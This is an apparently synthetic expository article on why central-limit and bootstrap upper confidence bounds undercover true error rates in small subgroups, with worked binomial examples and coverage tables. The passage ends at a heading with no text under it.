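# Bootstrap and central-limit upper confidence bounds on error rates in small subgroups, and when they undercover

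## What an upper bound on a group's error rate promises

An upper confidence bound on an error rate is a number, computed from labelled examples, that should be at or above the true error rate with a stated probability, usually 90% or 95%. Evaluators of machine-learning models need such bounds because the error rate observed in a small sample can be well below the true rate by chance. Most evaluators compute the bound using either the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent observations are roughly normally distributed, or the bootstrap, which resamples the observed data to estimate how much the average varies. Both methods are approximations that get worse as the sample shrinks.

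A subgroup's error rate has to be estimated from fewer cases than the overall rate. Suppose a hospital tests a diagnostic model on 2,000 labelled cases, and 1% of them come from patients with a rare condition. Any claim about those patients then rests on about 20 cases. If the model gets one of the 20 wrong, its observed error rate is 5%. But a model with a true error rate of 20% on the group would make at most one mistake in 20 cases about 7% of the time, so the hospital can't comfortably rule out a rate four times the one it observed.

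Groups this small are common. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the example of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark with around 300 problems in 23 categories, some of which hold fewer than three problems. Crossing attributes, such as sex, age and type of scanner, multiplies the number of groups and makes some of them very small, according to the documentation of *meval* (2025), a toolbox for subgroup analysis. Researchers usually compute an interval inside each group anyway. The clinical study *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) computes intervals for accuracy with an approximate formula and for a ranking measure with 1,000 bootstrap resamples per subgroup.

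### The terms

A loss is a number that scores one model output: 0 for correct and 1 for wrong in the simplest case, or anything in between for graded errors. The group risk R_g is the expected loss over all inputs that belong to group g, which for a 0-1 loss is just the group's true error rate. The calibration set consists of labelled examples that played no part in training, n of them in total and n_g from the group. From those n_g losses the evaluator computes an upper confidence bound, UCB_g, and wants it to satisfy

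P(R_g ≤ UCB_g) ≥ 1 − alpha.

Alpha is the failure probability the evaluator will accept, and 1 − alpha is the nominal level. The probability on the left, whatever it really turns out to be, is the coverage. When it falls below the nominal level, the bound undercovers. (Notation varies. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, write delta for the failure probability and keep alpha for the highest risk they will tolerate.)

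The probability is over calibration samples. R_g is fixed but unknown, and UCB_g changes with the data. If the hospital could draw a thousand fresh calibration sets and compute a 95% bound from each, about 950 or more of those bounds should be at or above R_g. The bound from the one set it has is either at or above R_g or below it. People often read the 95% as the probability that R_g lies below the computed bound. That is what a Bayesian credible bound means, as Bowyer and colleagues explain for intervals, and it requires a prior distribution over the risk.

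The group's size also varies between samples. With 2,000 cases and a 1% share, n_g averages 20 with a standard deviation of about 4.4. If the bound has at least 95% coverage at every fixed group size, its average coverage across sizes is also at least 95%, so the evaluator can treat n_g as fixed.

An upper bound is one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval is designed to miss the true error rate 2.5% of the time at each end, so its upper end is a nominal 97.5% upper bound, with a normal multiplier of 1.96 instead of the 1.64 used for a one-sided 95% bound. Many published coverage figures are for two-sided intervals and combine misses at both ends. For a safety claim, the two kinds of miss have very different consequences: a bound that is too high leads the hospital to collect more data than it needed or hold back a model that was fine, while a bound that is too low leads it to use a model on patients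 for whom the model errs more often than anyone believes.

That is why the inequality says "at least". Morris, White and Crowther (2017), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, trace the stricter reading, in which exactly 95% of intervals must contain the truth, to Jerzy Neyman's original account of confidence intervals. They note that the "at least" version is less well known, and that people therefore treat overcoverage and undercoverage as similar faults. A bound that always equals 1 satisfies "at least" with perfect coverage but is useless, so Bates and colleagues report how far each bound typically sits above the true mean as well as how often it holds.

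### Certifying a group and choosing a threshold

The simplest use of the bound is certification. The evaluator fixes a tolerance epsilon, say 10%, and approves the model for the group if UCB_g ≤ epsilon. If the group's true risk R_g exceeds epsilon, the model is approved only when UCB_g < R_g, which means the bound has failed. A valid bound fails with probability at most alpha, so with alpha = 5%, a bad model passes at most 5% of the time. The share of approved models that are bad can be much higher. If a vendor submits 100 models that all exceed the tolerance, up to five will pass on average, and every approved model will be bad.

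The other use of an upper bound is to pick an operating setting. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models*, study a system with a slow language model that reasons at length and a fast one that doesn't. Each fast answer gets an uncertainty score between 0 and 1. The system keeps the answer if the score is at most a threshold u and otherwise calls the slow model. In their main experiments, the loss is 1 when the slow model would have been right and the system's answer is wrong. An input sent to the slow model therefore has zero loss, so raising u reduces computation but never lowers the group risk R_g(u). For each group, they compute an upper bound on R_g(u) at every candidate u and take the largest u whose bound is at most epsilon.

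There is a worry here. The guarantee holds for each fixed u, but the evaluator picks u after seeing the data, and picking the most permissive setting that passes might mean picking a lucky one. Bates and colleagues prove that monotone risk removes the problem, and for a finite list of settings the argument is short:

1. Line the settings up from most cautious to least, and let u0 be the most cautious one whose true risk exceeds epsilon. Nobody knows u0, but it doesn't depend on the calibration data.
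2. Because risk never falls as u rises, every unsafe setting is u0 or lies beyond it.
3. The evaluator accepts settings in order and stops at the first one whose bound exceeds epsilon. To end on an unsafe setting, the evaluator must have accepted u0.
4. Accepting u0 means that its bound was at most epsilon while its true risk was above epsilon. That is one bound failing at one fixed setting, which happens with probability at most alpha.

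Huang and colleagues state their rule as a maximum, without the stop at the first failure. The risk never falls as u rises, and the two rules agree whenever the same is true of the computed bound.

Some risks can both rise and fall as the threshold increases, such as the false discovery rate, the share of wrong labels among those a model outputs. For these risks, *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) runs a hypothesis test for each setting and corrects for multiple testing. If a search could choose any setting that passed, and 100 unsafe settings each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass more than 99% of the time. Neighbouring settings share data, so the real figure is lower. The paper's simplest remedy is to divide alpha by the number of settings. Another, which needs no correction, is to fix the order of the settings before looking at the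 calibration data and stop testing at the first failure.

The proof holds however the evaluator computes the bound, as long as the bound has its stated coverage at u0. If a nominal 95% bound covers only 88% of the time there, the chosen threshold can be unsafe 12% of the time. Huang and colleagues explicitly assume valid coverage and then use a CLT bound, which they describe as suitable for sufficiently large samples. On one of their benchmarks, all the subject categories share 300 calibration problems.

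### How to measure coverage

Coverage can't be checked directly on real data because R_g is unknown, so statisticians estimate it by simulation. They choose a distribution whose mean they know, draw a calibration set from it, compute the bound, record whether it lies at or above the known mean, and repeat. The fraction of repetitions in which it does is an estimate of the coverage. Its standard error is sqrt(c(1 − c)/N) for coverage c and N repetitions, which Morris and colleagues call the Monte Carlo standard error. They calculate that 1,900 repetitions reduce it to half a percentage point when coverage is near 95%. They also reviewed 100 articles with simulation studies from one journal volume and found that 93 didn't mention Monte Carlo standard error.

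Stricter levels need far more repetitions, because a bound that fails one time in a thousand would fail only about twice in 1,900 runs, too few to estimate its failure rate. Bates and colleagues ran one million repetitions for each combination of distribution, sample size and failure probability, with failure probabilities as low as 0.001. They found that, unless the sample is large, the CLT bound can fall short of its nominal coverage, especially when the true mean is small.

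For 0-1 losses, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution, so adding up binomial probabilities gives the exact coverage without simulation. Suppose a group has 20 examples and a true error rate of 10%. If the sample contains no errors, the estimated spread is zero, so the 95% normal upper bound is also zero and fails. With one error the bound is about 13%, which is high enough, and it also holds for larger counts. A sample has no errors with probability 0.9^20, or 12.2%, so coverage is 87.8%. If the true rate is 15%, the bound also fails with one error, and coverage drops to 82.4%. A two-sided 95% interval at the 10% rate misses in 12.4% of samples, and nearly all of these misses understate the error rate. The interval lies below the true rate in 12.2% of samples and above it in 0.2%.

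The coverage a simulation reports depends on which true risks it uses. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 datasets for each at several sizes. With 100 questions, their 95% normal intervals covered the truth 92.5% of the time. That figure averages over models that are right half the time and models that are almost always right, and Morris and colleagues advise against averaging over true values. At an error rate of 2%, a sample of 100 contains no errors 13% of the time. The normal interval then shrinks to zero width and misses the true rate, so coverage is at most 87%. Evaluators usually expect a low error rate in a group they hope to certify, so the average overstates the coverage they would get.

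Coverage can be partially checked with real data in two ways. One can treat a large labelled dataset as the whole population and draw small samples from it, though Morris and colleagues warn that the results then apply to a population with exactly that dataset's characteristics. One can also split the data into calibration and test parts many times and count the splits in which the group's test error exceeds the tolerance. Huang and colleagues repeat each experiment 100 times, but they average each group's test error over the repetitions before comparing it with the tolerance, which can hide failures. If a group's error were 2% in 70 repetitions and 10% in the other 30, the average would be 4.4%, under a tolerance of 5%, even though the error exceeded the tolerance in 30% of repetitions and the nominal level allows 5%. Their finding that the average excess is zero in every group is good news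 about typical behaviour, but it doesn't measure coverage.

### Coverage of a prediction set

"Coverage" has a different meaning in conformal prediction, a method that uses a calibration set to turn a model's output into a set of plausible answers. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, state the guarantee that the correct answer for a fresh test case falls in the set with probability at least 1 − alpha, where the probability averages over both the calibration data and the test case. This guarantee concerns one future outcome, whereas an upper confidence bound concerns R_g, a fixed property of the group.

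Once the calibration set is fixed, the share of future cases that the prediction sets will cover is a fixed number, but it varies from one calibration set to another. Angelopoulos and Bates show that it follows a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1) times alpha rounded down. With 1,000 calibration points and alpha at 10%, the share is typically between 88% and 92%. With 20 points it averages 90.5%, which satisfies the guarantee, but it is below 90% in 39% of calibration samples. A conformal guarantee therefore doesn't provide 95% confidence that the long-run miss rate is below 10%. That requires an upper confidence bound on the miss rate, with each missed answer counted as a loss of 1.

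### Why an average says little about a rare group

Angelopoulos and Bates show how average coverage can hide failures in a small group, using two groups that make up 90% and 10% of a population. If the prediction sets always contain the right answer for the large group and never for the small one, overall coverage still meets a 90% target.

Milder versions occur in practice. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, audited forecasts of Alzheimer's disease markers. Bands calibrated on all patients fell short of their target coverage by an average of 6.1 percentage points for groups at high clinical risk (95% interval 3.3 to 8.9), but showed no average shortfall for demographic groups. In one cohort the 90% band covered 82.5% of visits by patients with severe symptoms, though this figure is rough because it is based on only 40 visits, 33 of which were covered.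 Huang and colleagues found the same pattern for error rates. On a set of logic puzzles with a tolerance of 8%, a single threshold for all puzzles gave an overall error of about 6%, but the amounts by which individual groups exceeded the tolerance added up to 10.3 percentage points.

The overall risk guarantees least about the rarest groups. If group g makes up a share p of all inputs, the overall risk R is p times the group's risk R_g plus the contribution of everyone else, which can't be negative. We can therefore conclude only that R_g is at most R/p. The hospital's rare condition has p = 1%, so an overall error rate of 2% is compatible with the model being wrong about every patient who has it. Showing from the average alone that the group's error rate is at most 10% would require an overall rate of 0.1% or less, or at most two errors in 2,000 cases, before any allowance for sampling error.

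## How the normal and bootstrap bounds are computed

For a group with n_g labelled examples, the normal and bootstrap bounds all start from the sample mean loss M, which is the observed error rate when the loss is 0-1. The methods differ in how far above M they put the bound.

### The normal bound

The normal bound gets that distance from the central limit theorem, in four steps:

1. Let sigma be the standard deviation of a single loss in the group. By the theorem, the distribution of (M − R_g) / (sigma / sqrt(n_g)) approaches the standard normal distribution as n_g grows.
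2. Nobody knows sigma, so the evaluator replaces it with S, the standard deviation of the losses in the sample. (S² is the sum of squared differences from M, divided by n_g − 1.) Slutsky's theorem, a standard result about limits, permits the swap: S converges to sigma, so the ratio T = (M − R_g) / (S / sqrt(n_g)) approaches the same normal distribution.
3. A standard normal variable is at least −z with probability 1 − alpha, where z is the normal quantile for the nominal level, 1.645 at 95%. In a large group, T ≥ −z therefore holds with probability close to 1 − alpha.
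4. Solving T ≥ −z for R_g gives R_g ≤ M + z × S / sqrt(n_g).

The right-hand side is the bound:

UCB_g = M + z × S / sqrt(n_g)

S / sqrt(n_g) is the standard error, an estimate of how much M varies from sample to sample. Bates and colleagues give the bound in this form and require only that the loss have a finite variance, which every loss between 0 and 1 does. But steps 1 and 2 are results about the limit of large n_g, and they don't establish how large n_g must be for the approximation to be good.

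Step 2 also ignores the noise in S. In a small sample S can easily be too low, which makes the margin too short. If the individual losses were normally distributed, T would exactly follow Student's t-distribution with n_g − 1 degrees of freedom, so many evaluators replace z with the matching t quantile. At 95% this is 1.83 for ten examples, 1.73 for 20 and 1.66 for 100. Real losses are never exactly normal, but *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) argues that the t quantile still helps in practice.

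For 0-1 losses the formula simplifies, because the variance of a 0-1 loss depends only on its mean. The bound becomes

UCB_g = M + z × sqrt(M(1 − M) / n_g),

which statisticians call the Wald bound. Bowyer and colleagues note that several recent works on evaluating language models recommend or use the interval built this way. By convention it keeps z. Hesterberg's reason is that, given the error rate, there is no separate variance left to estimate. That is true, but the evaluator doesn't have the error rate. When M is too low, the estimated variance is usually too low as well, so the bound starts from too low a point and then adds too small a margin.

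Suppose a model makes 5 errors on 100 examples from a group. The standard error is sqrt(0.05 × 0.95 / 100), or about 2.2 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.645 gives a margin of 3.6 points and a 95% upper bound of 8.6%. Using the t quantile, or S with its n_g − 1 divisor, moves the bound by less than a tenth of a point. The exact binomial bound is 10.2%, the largest error rate that would produce five or fewer errors at least 5% of the time.

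### The bootstrap

Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, introduced another way to find out how much an estimate varies. One of the paper's examples was the error rate of a linear classifier. If an evaluator could draw thousands of fresh samples from the group, the variation in M would be plain to see. With only one sample, the evaluator treats that sample as a stand-in for the whole group and draws from it instead:

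1. Draw n_g losses at random from the group's n_g losses, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some losses will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute the mean of this resample, M*.
3. Repeat B times, where B is usually a thousand or more.

The B values of M* make up the bootstrap distribution. The method relies on their spread around M resembling the spread of M around R_g. Because the distribution centres on M, not R_g, averaging the resample means does not improve the estimate of the risk. Hesterberg notes that it would only add random noise to M.

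As with coverage, 0-1 losses need no simulation here. With 5 errors in 100, the number of errors in a resample is binomial with 100 trials and a 5% rate. These are the cumulative probabilities that matter below:

| Errors in the resample | Share of resamples with that many or fewer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7% |
| 2 | 11.8% |
| 4 | 43.6% |
| 5 | 61.6% |
| 7 | 87.2% |
| 8 | 93.7% |
| 9 | 97.2% |
| 10 | 98.9% |

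### Four bounds from the same resamples

Statisticians turn these resamples into a bound in several ways. Q(p) is the p-quantile of the resample means, the smallest value with at least a fraction p of them at or below it.

The simplest choice is the percentile bound:

UCB_g = Q(1 − alpha)

The percentile bound here is 9%, since 93.7% of resamples contain eight or fewer errors and 97.2% contain nine or fewer. Hesterberg says that the percentile interval has no particular derivation and "just works". Computing a percentile bound on the logarithm of the error rate and then converting back gives the same answer, which is not true of the normal bound.

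The basic bound, which Hesterberg calls the reverse percentile bound, does have a derivation. Assume that M* − M has the same distribution as M − R_g. In about 95% of resamples, M* is at least Q(0.05), so M* − M is at least Q(0.05) − M. By the assumption, M − R_g is also at least Q(0.05) − M about 95% of the time. Rearranging gives

UCB_g = 2M − Q(alpha).

In the example, Q(0.05) is 2%, because only 3.7% of resamples have one error or none. The basic bound is therefore 10% − 2% = 8%.

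The bootstrap-t applies the same reasoning to the ratio T instead of the raw difference. For each resample, the evaluator computes the resample's own standard deviation S* and the ratio

T* = (M* − M) / (S* / sqrt(n_g)).

The alpha-quantile of these ratios, written t*(alpha), replaces −z in the normal bound:

UCB_g = M − t*(alpha) × S / sqrt(n_g)

The bootstrap here computes its critical values from the dataset itself, whereas the t bound takes them from a table for normal data. Hall, in *On the Bootstrap and Confidence Intervals*, interprets this as implicitly estimating the leading correction to the normal approximation. In the example, T* is −2.13 for a resample with two errors and −4.0 for a resample with one. The 5% quantile of T* is −2.13, further from zero than the normal quantile of −1.645, and the resulting bound is 9.7%.

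BCa, short for "bias-corrected and accelerated", goes back to the percentile bound but changes which percentile to use:

UCB_g = Q(Φ(z0 + (z0 + z) / (1 − a(z0 + z))))

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. DiCiccio and Efron (1996), in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, motivate the formula by assuming that on some transformed scale the estimate is normal, but with a bias and a standard error that varies with the true value. The evaluator does not need to find that scale. The constant z0 measures the bias and is computed from the share of resample means that fall below M. The acceleration a measures how quickly the standard error changes. For a mean, it is the skewness of the sample divided by 6 × sqrt(n_g). If both constants are zero, BCa reduces to the percentile bound.

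The acceleration, a, matters because the standard error can grow as the parameter rises above its estimate. In an example from DiCiccio and Efron, a is 0.105, so at a point 1.645 standard errors above the estimate, the standard error is 17% larger. Measured with that larger standard error, the point is only 1.40 standard errors away. In the 5-in-100 sample, a is 0.069.

The bias constant causes more trouble with 0-1 losses. The usual formula counts resamples strictly below M, but here 18% of resamples have exactly five errors and tie with M. Counting only the 43.6% below M gives z0 = −0.16, so BCa takes the 93.2nd percentile, which is a bound of 8%. Adding half of the ties gives z0 = 0.07, which moves BCa to the 97.7th percentile and the bound to 10%. *A technical note on the computation of BCa bootstrap confidence intervals* describes a correction that MedCalc's statistics software makes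 to the usual formula. An evaluator with a tolerance of 9% could approve or reject the same model on the same data, depending on how the software handles ties.

### Why the basic bound errs in the wrong direction

One way to compare the bounds is to compute, for each, the probability of five or fewer errors if the true error rate equaled that bound. A 95% upper bound should exclude only rates for which this probability is below 5%.

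| Method | 95% upper bound | Chance of five or fewer errors in 100 at that true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8.0% | 18% |
| Normal | 8.6% | 13% |
| Percentile | 9.0% | 10% |
| Bootstrap-t | 9.7% | 7% |
| BCa, half of ties counted | 10.0% | 6% |
| Exact binomial | 10.2% | 5% |

The basic bound excludes a true rate of, say, 8.5%, though a group with that rate would have an observed error rate this low or lower about one time in seven. The bound's error comes from the assumption behind its derivation. The bootstrap distribution at 5% can't go below zero, so its right side is longer than its left. The percentile bound adds the length of the right side, 4 points, to M. The basic bound reflects the distribution, so it adds the length of the left side, 3 points. The exact bound is 5.2 points above M.

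Flipping would be right if M − R_g had the same distribution whatever the true rate, but for error rates the distribution depends on the true rate. The observed rate in 100 examples has a standard deviation of 2.2 points when the true rate is 5%, and 3.0 points when it is 10%. An upper bound has to rule out higher rates, and at those rates the sample can fall further below the truth than the resamples suggest. Hesterberg says that the basic interval does "exactly the wrong thing" for skewed data, and advises against using it in practice.

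A quantity is a pivot if its distribution doesn't depend on the unknown parameter. The difference M − R_g is a poor pivot for error rates. T is a better one because dividing by the standard error removes much of the dependence, which is the argument for using the bootstrap-t. Hall (1988), in *Theoretical Comparison of Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, compared seven bootstrap methods and found the bootstrap-t and BCa the most promising, while some of the others led to serious errors in coverage. The comparison is based on how the errors shrink as samples grow, and the bootstrap-t and BCa converge faster than the normal bound.

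That ranking is less certain in small groups. DiCiccio and Efron concede that the better bootstrap intervals have had a less striking advantage in small samples when the method assumes nothing about the shape of the data. They also warn that the bootstrap-t can be numerically unstable and give very long intervals. This can happen with 0-1 losses because a resample without errors has S* = 0, so its T* is minus infinity. With 5 errors in 100, only 0.6% of resamples have no errors, and the 5% quantile isn't affected. With 2 errors in 100, 13% have none, so t*(0.05) is minus infinity and the bound is infinite. Most software hides this by dropping such resamples or adding a small constant to S*, and the bound then depends on that choice.

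### What more resamples do

The number of resamples, B, controls how closely the simulation reproduces the full bootstrap distribution, which the binomial table gives exactly for 5 errors in 100. The percentile bound from that table is 9%, but a run with B = 200 returns 8% about a quarter of the time, because by chance enough resamples have eight or fewer errors. This happens in about one run in 20 with B = 1,000 and almost never with B = 10,000.

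Recommended values of B have risen as computing power has grown. According to Hesterberg, Efron suggested in 1993 that 200 resamples, or even 25, were enough for a standard error and 1,000 for a confidence interval. DiCiccio and Efron use about 2,000 for BCa. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 for routine work, and calculates that a nominal 2.5% tail needs about 15,000 to have a 95% chance of being between 2.25% and 2.75%. The same calculation for a one-sided 5% tail gives about 7,300.

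The main reason to use a large number of resamples, B, is that two people with the same data should get the same answer. With a small B, a vendor could also rerun the bootstrap with new random seeds until the model passes. Coverage is a weaker reason, because Hesterberg points out that with few resamples the bound is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and the errors roughly balance. Hall (1986), in *On the Number of Bootstrap Simulations Required to Construct a Confidence Interval*, adds that a small B can make the interval longer.

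More resamples can't add information about the group, however. As B grows, the percentile bound in the example converges to 9%, which is still more than a point below the exact bound. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 resamples for every bootstrap interval in their simulations, and coverage on small datasets was still well below nominal. Increasing B makes the histogram smoother and brings it closer to its own limiting shape, which is lopsided for a group with five errors. *Bootstrap Estimate Evaluation*, part of the documentation for the fairness audit toolkit EquiBoots, is therefore right to recommend a large B (more than 5,000 resamples) but mistaken in its reason, which is that the user is then "properly estimating the normal distribution".

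### Small groups with symmetric losses

In small groups, the percentile bound is too low even when losses are symmetric, for example when answers are graded from 0 to 1 and the scores are spread evenly around their average.

One cause is that the bootstrap treats the sample as the population. The variance of that stand-in population is the sum of squared differences from M divided by n_g, where S² divides the same sum by n_g − 1. The standard deviation of M* is therefore

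sqrt((n_g − 1) / n_g) × S / sqrt(n_g),

which is too small by the factor in front. Hesterberg calls this narrowness bias. The other cause is that, for symmetric data, the 95th percentile of the resample means is about z standard deviations above M, and makes no allowance for the noise in S that the t quantile covers.

For ten graded answers with a mean loss of 0.30 and S = 0.20, the t bound adds 1.83 × 0.063 to the mean, giving 0.416. The percentile bound adds roughly 1.645 × 0.060, giving 0.399, so its margin is about 15% shorter. The table shows the combined effect of the smaller multiplier and smaller standard error at other sample sizes. Its last column gives the failure rate of a nominal 95% bound with both faults when the losses are normal.

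| n_g | Bootstrap spread relative to S / sqrt(n_g) | z relative to t | Margin too short by | Failure rate (nominal 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.894 | 0.772 | 31% | 10.8% |
| 10 | 0.949 | 0.897 | 15% | 7.7% |
| 20 | 0.975 | 0.951 | 7% | 6.3% |
| 40 | 0.987 | 0.976 | 4% | 5.6% |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 1% | 5.2% |

The actual percentile bound does slightly worse than this because it also follows chance skewness in the small sample. The normal bound has only the second fault, and at n_g = 10 it misses 6.7% of the time. At stricter levels, the miss rate is a larger multiple of its target. Hesterberg reports that a tail that should miss 2.5% of the time misses 7.7% of the time with five observations and 4.8% with ten.

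Hesterberg says that many people have it backward when they choose the bootstrap because their sample is small and they distrust the normal formula. In simulations with strongly skewed data, which should favor the bootstrap, the ordinary t interval was still more accurate than the percentile interval for samples of up to about 34 observations. *Quantifying Uncertainty* (2024), which reviews earlier empirical studies of the bootstrap, describes the cases where its theory fails as pathological and of limited practical importance. But it also warns that large-sample theory doesn't always predict performance in finite samples, and that warning is the relevant point for a group of ten.

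The percentile bootstrap bound can be repaired in several simple ways. An evaluator can use a more extreme percentile, chosen to match the t bound on normal data. For ten examples and a nominal 95% bound, that is the 97.3rd percentile. Drawing resamples of n_g − 1 examples instead of n_g restores the right spread for a mean, and so does leaving out one random example before each resample and then drawing n_g from the rest. These two resampling methods correct only the narrowness bias, and the resulting bound still corresponds to z rather than t. The bootstrap-t corrects for both, and in Hesterberg's simulations with normal data it did extremely well even for very small samples.

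### Resampling within the group or across the whole calibration set

To bootstrap many groups, an evaluator can either resample each group separately, always drawing n_g examples from it, or resample the whole calibration set, group labels included, and recompute every group's mean each time. Whole-set resampling takes a single loop and lets group sizes vary between resamples.

That variation can leave a tiny group out of a resample. A given draw misses a group of 3 with probability 1 − 3/n, so all n draws miss it with probability (1 − 3/n)^n, which is close to e^−3, or 5%. In 10,000 resamples the group is absent from about 500, and its error rate there is undefined. Another 37% of resamples contain only one or two draws from it. If the code records an empty group as having no errors, the bound will be too low. Hesterberg describes the same problem in regression, where a category with five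 observations can disappear from a resample or, worse, keep only one or two observations, in which case the software "would silently produce garbage".

Hesterberg's general rule is to resample the way the data arose, but to hold fixed what the evaluator already knows, including group sizes. This fits the earlier argument that a bound with the right coverage at every fixed n_g has the right coverage overall. DiCiccio and Efron likewise use a separate empirical distribution for each group in the several-group problem. The rule is especially clear when the evaluator chose the group sizes in advance, for instance by recruiting exactly 20 patients with the rare condition, because resampling the whole set would simulate variation in group size that could never have occurred.

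Resampling the whole dataset lets the group size vary, which makes the resample means more variable. At n_g = 10 this nearly cancels the narrowness bias, leaving the bootstrap spread about 1% above S / sqrt(n_g) instead of 5% below. The margin is still about 10% too short because it uses z instead of t. Resampling within groups keeps each group's full narrowness bias, however large the combined dataset is. Hesterberg encountered an extreme case at the U.K. Department of Work and Pensions, which wanted to bootstrap a survey of welfare cheating with two people in each stratum. The bootstrap standard error would have been sqrt(1/2) times the correct value, or about 29% too small, however many strata there were.

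Toolkits now routinely bootstrap by subgroup, and the percentile method is a common default. EquiBoots computes each metric for every subgroup in each resample and reports the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. Its worked example, an audit by race, uses 5,001 resamples and a minimum group size of 150. Narrowness bias hardly matters at that size, but skewed losses still do. For 5 errors in 100, the 97.5th percentile is 10%, while the exact bound at that level is 11.3%.

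## Groups with few or no observed errors

The normal and bootstrap formulas use the errors in the sample to estimate how much the mean loss varies, so they don't work when the sample has no errors. Suppose a model answers all 20 examples from a group correctly. The standard deviation S is then 0, so the normal bound is also 0, as in the earlier coverage example. The bootstrap bound is 0 too, because every resample consists of 20 zeros.

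| Method | Calculation with no errors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 + 1.645 × 0 | 0 |
| Percentile | 95th percentile of a column of zeros | 0 |
| Basic | 2 × 0 − 0 | 0 |
| BCa | the skewness in the acceleration is 0/0 | undefined |
| Bootstrap-t | every ratio T* is 0/0 | undefined |

An upper bound of 0 implies that the model never errs on the group, but a model with a 5% error rate would get all 20 examples right 36% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues found that both the normal and the bootstrap intervals had zero width for some models on the 15 questions of a 2025 mathematics competition. A model that can solve 90% of questions like these has a 21% chance of a perfect score.

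A model with a bound of 0 also passes any tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 1%, the group has 50 labelled examples and the model's true error rate there is 3%. The model makes no errors in 22% of samples and passes each time, although the evaluator accepted only a 5% chance of passing a model that exceeds the tolerance.

### A ceiling on coverage

Let p be the group's true error rate, and assume it is above zero. If the n examples are independent, the sample contains no errors with probability (1 − p)^n. The bound is then 0, which is below p, so it fails. It may fail in other samples too. Coverage is therefore at most

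1 − (1 − p)^n.

The coverage ceiling applies to any method that returns 0 on an error-free sample, and it doesn't depend on the nominal level. Moving from a 95% to a 99.9% central-limit bound raises the multiplier on the estimated standard error from 1.645 to 3.09, but that standard error is zero when the sample has no errors, so the bound is still 0.

| Examples in the group | p = 0.5% | p = 1% | p = 2% | p = 5% |
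|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.5% | 18.2% | 33.2% | 64.2% |
| 50 | 22.2% | 39.5% | 63.6% | 92.3% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 63.4% | 86.7% | 99.4% |
| 200 | 63.3% | 86.6% | 98.2% | above 99.9% |
| 300 | 77.8% | 95.1% | 99.8% | above 99.9% |
| Size at which the ceiling reaches 95% | 598 | 299 | 149 | 59 |

For any fixed sample size, the ceiling on coverage goes to zero as the error rate does. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) points this out for the normal interval. Some of these failures are harmless. If the true rate is 0.01%, a bound of 0 is too low by only 0.01 percentage points. The failures that matter are in groups of 20 to 50, where observing no errors is quite compatible with a true error rate of 5%.

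### When the sample has one or two errors

Take 100 examples and a true error rate of 2%.

| Errors in the sample | Probability | 95% normal bound | 95% percentile bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 27.1% | 2.6% | 3% |
| 2 | 27.3% | 4.3% | 5% |
| 3 or more | 32.3% | 5.8% or more | 6% or more |

Both bounds fall below the true rate only when there are no observed errors, so both cover it 86.7% of the time. With one observed error, the basic bound exactly equals the true rate of 2%, so it only just holds. If the true rate were 2.1%, the basic bound would also fail with one error, and its coverage would be 62%.

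The normal bound has the same problem in larger groups, where even a sample with one error can give a bound below the true rate. After one error in n examples, the bound is about 2.64/n. If the true rate is 1%, this bound stays above it up to n = 264, where coverage is 93.0%. At n = 265 the bound falls just below 1%, so samples with one error miss the true rate, as error-free samples already did, and coverage drops to 74.4%. The percentile bound after one error is 3/n, so its coverage drops at a slightly larger n, from 95% with 299 examples to 80% with 301.

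Coverage drops again when two errors are no longer enough for the upper bound to reach the true error rate, then again for three, and so on. For low error rates, the positions of these drops depend almost entirely on the expected number of errors, n times p.

| Expected errors at the drop | Coverage of the 95% normal bound just before | Just after |
|---|---|---|
| 2.65 | 93% | 74% |
| 4.33 | 93% | 81% |
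| 5.85 | 93% | 83% |
| 10.0 | 93% | 87% |
| 15.2 | 94% | 89% |

Between drops, coverage rises to 93% or 94% but never reaches 95%. With a true rate of 1%, the fourth drop in the table comes at 1,002 examples, a sample that few evaluators would call small. Brown and colleagues show the same sawtooth pattern for the two-sided interval. At a true rate of 0.5%, coverage rises to 94.5% with 591 examples, then falls to 79.2% with 592.

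The usual rules of thumb for the normal interval don't guarantee its nominal coverage. Brown and colleagues collected the conditions that 11 popular textbooks set for using the interval. A common one is that the expected numbers of errors and correct answers are both at least 5. They prove that when this condition holds, the coverage of the two-sided 95% interval can still be as low as about 87%, even in the limit of large samples. Requiring at least 10 raises this minimum to 93%. An evaluator can't check either condition, because the expected number of errors depends on the unknown error rate.

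Some textbooks instead apply the condition to the number of observed errors. Brown and colleagues call this useless, because coverage is a property of the procedure over all samples, including those the condition rules out. The evaluator still needs a bound for those samples. If the evaluator uses the exact binomial bound for fewer than five errors and the normal bound otherwise, the bound can fall when the model makes one more error. With 100 examples, four errors give a bound of 8.9% and five give 8.6%.

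Few observed errors can also lead an evaluator to choose an unsafe threshold. The earlier proof showed that the search can select an unsafe setting only if it accepts the most cautious unsafe one. Suppose that setting's true risk is just above a 10% tolerance and the group has 30 calibration examples. The normal bound is 8.7% after one error and 14.2% after two, so the evaluator accepts the setting whenever the sample has at most one error. This happens 18% of the time, rather than 5%.

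### Why resampling cannot help

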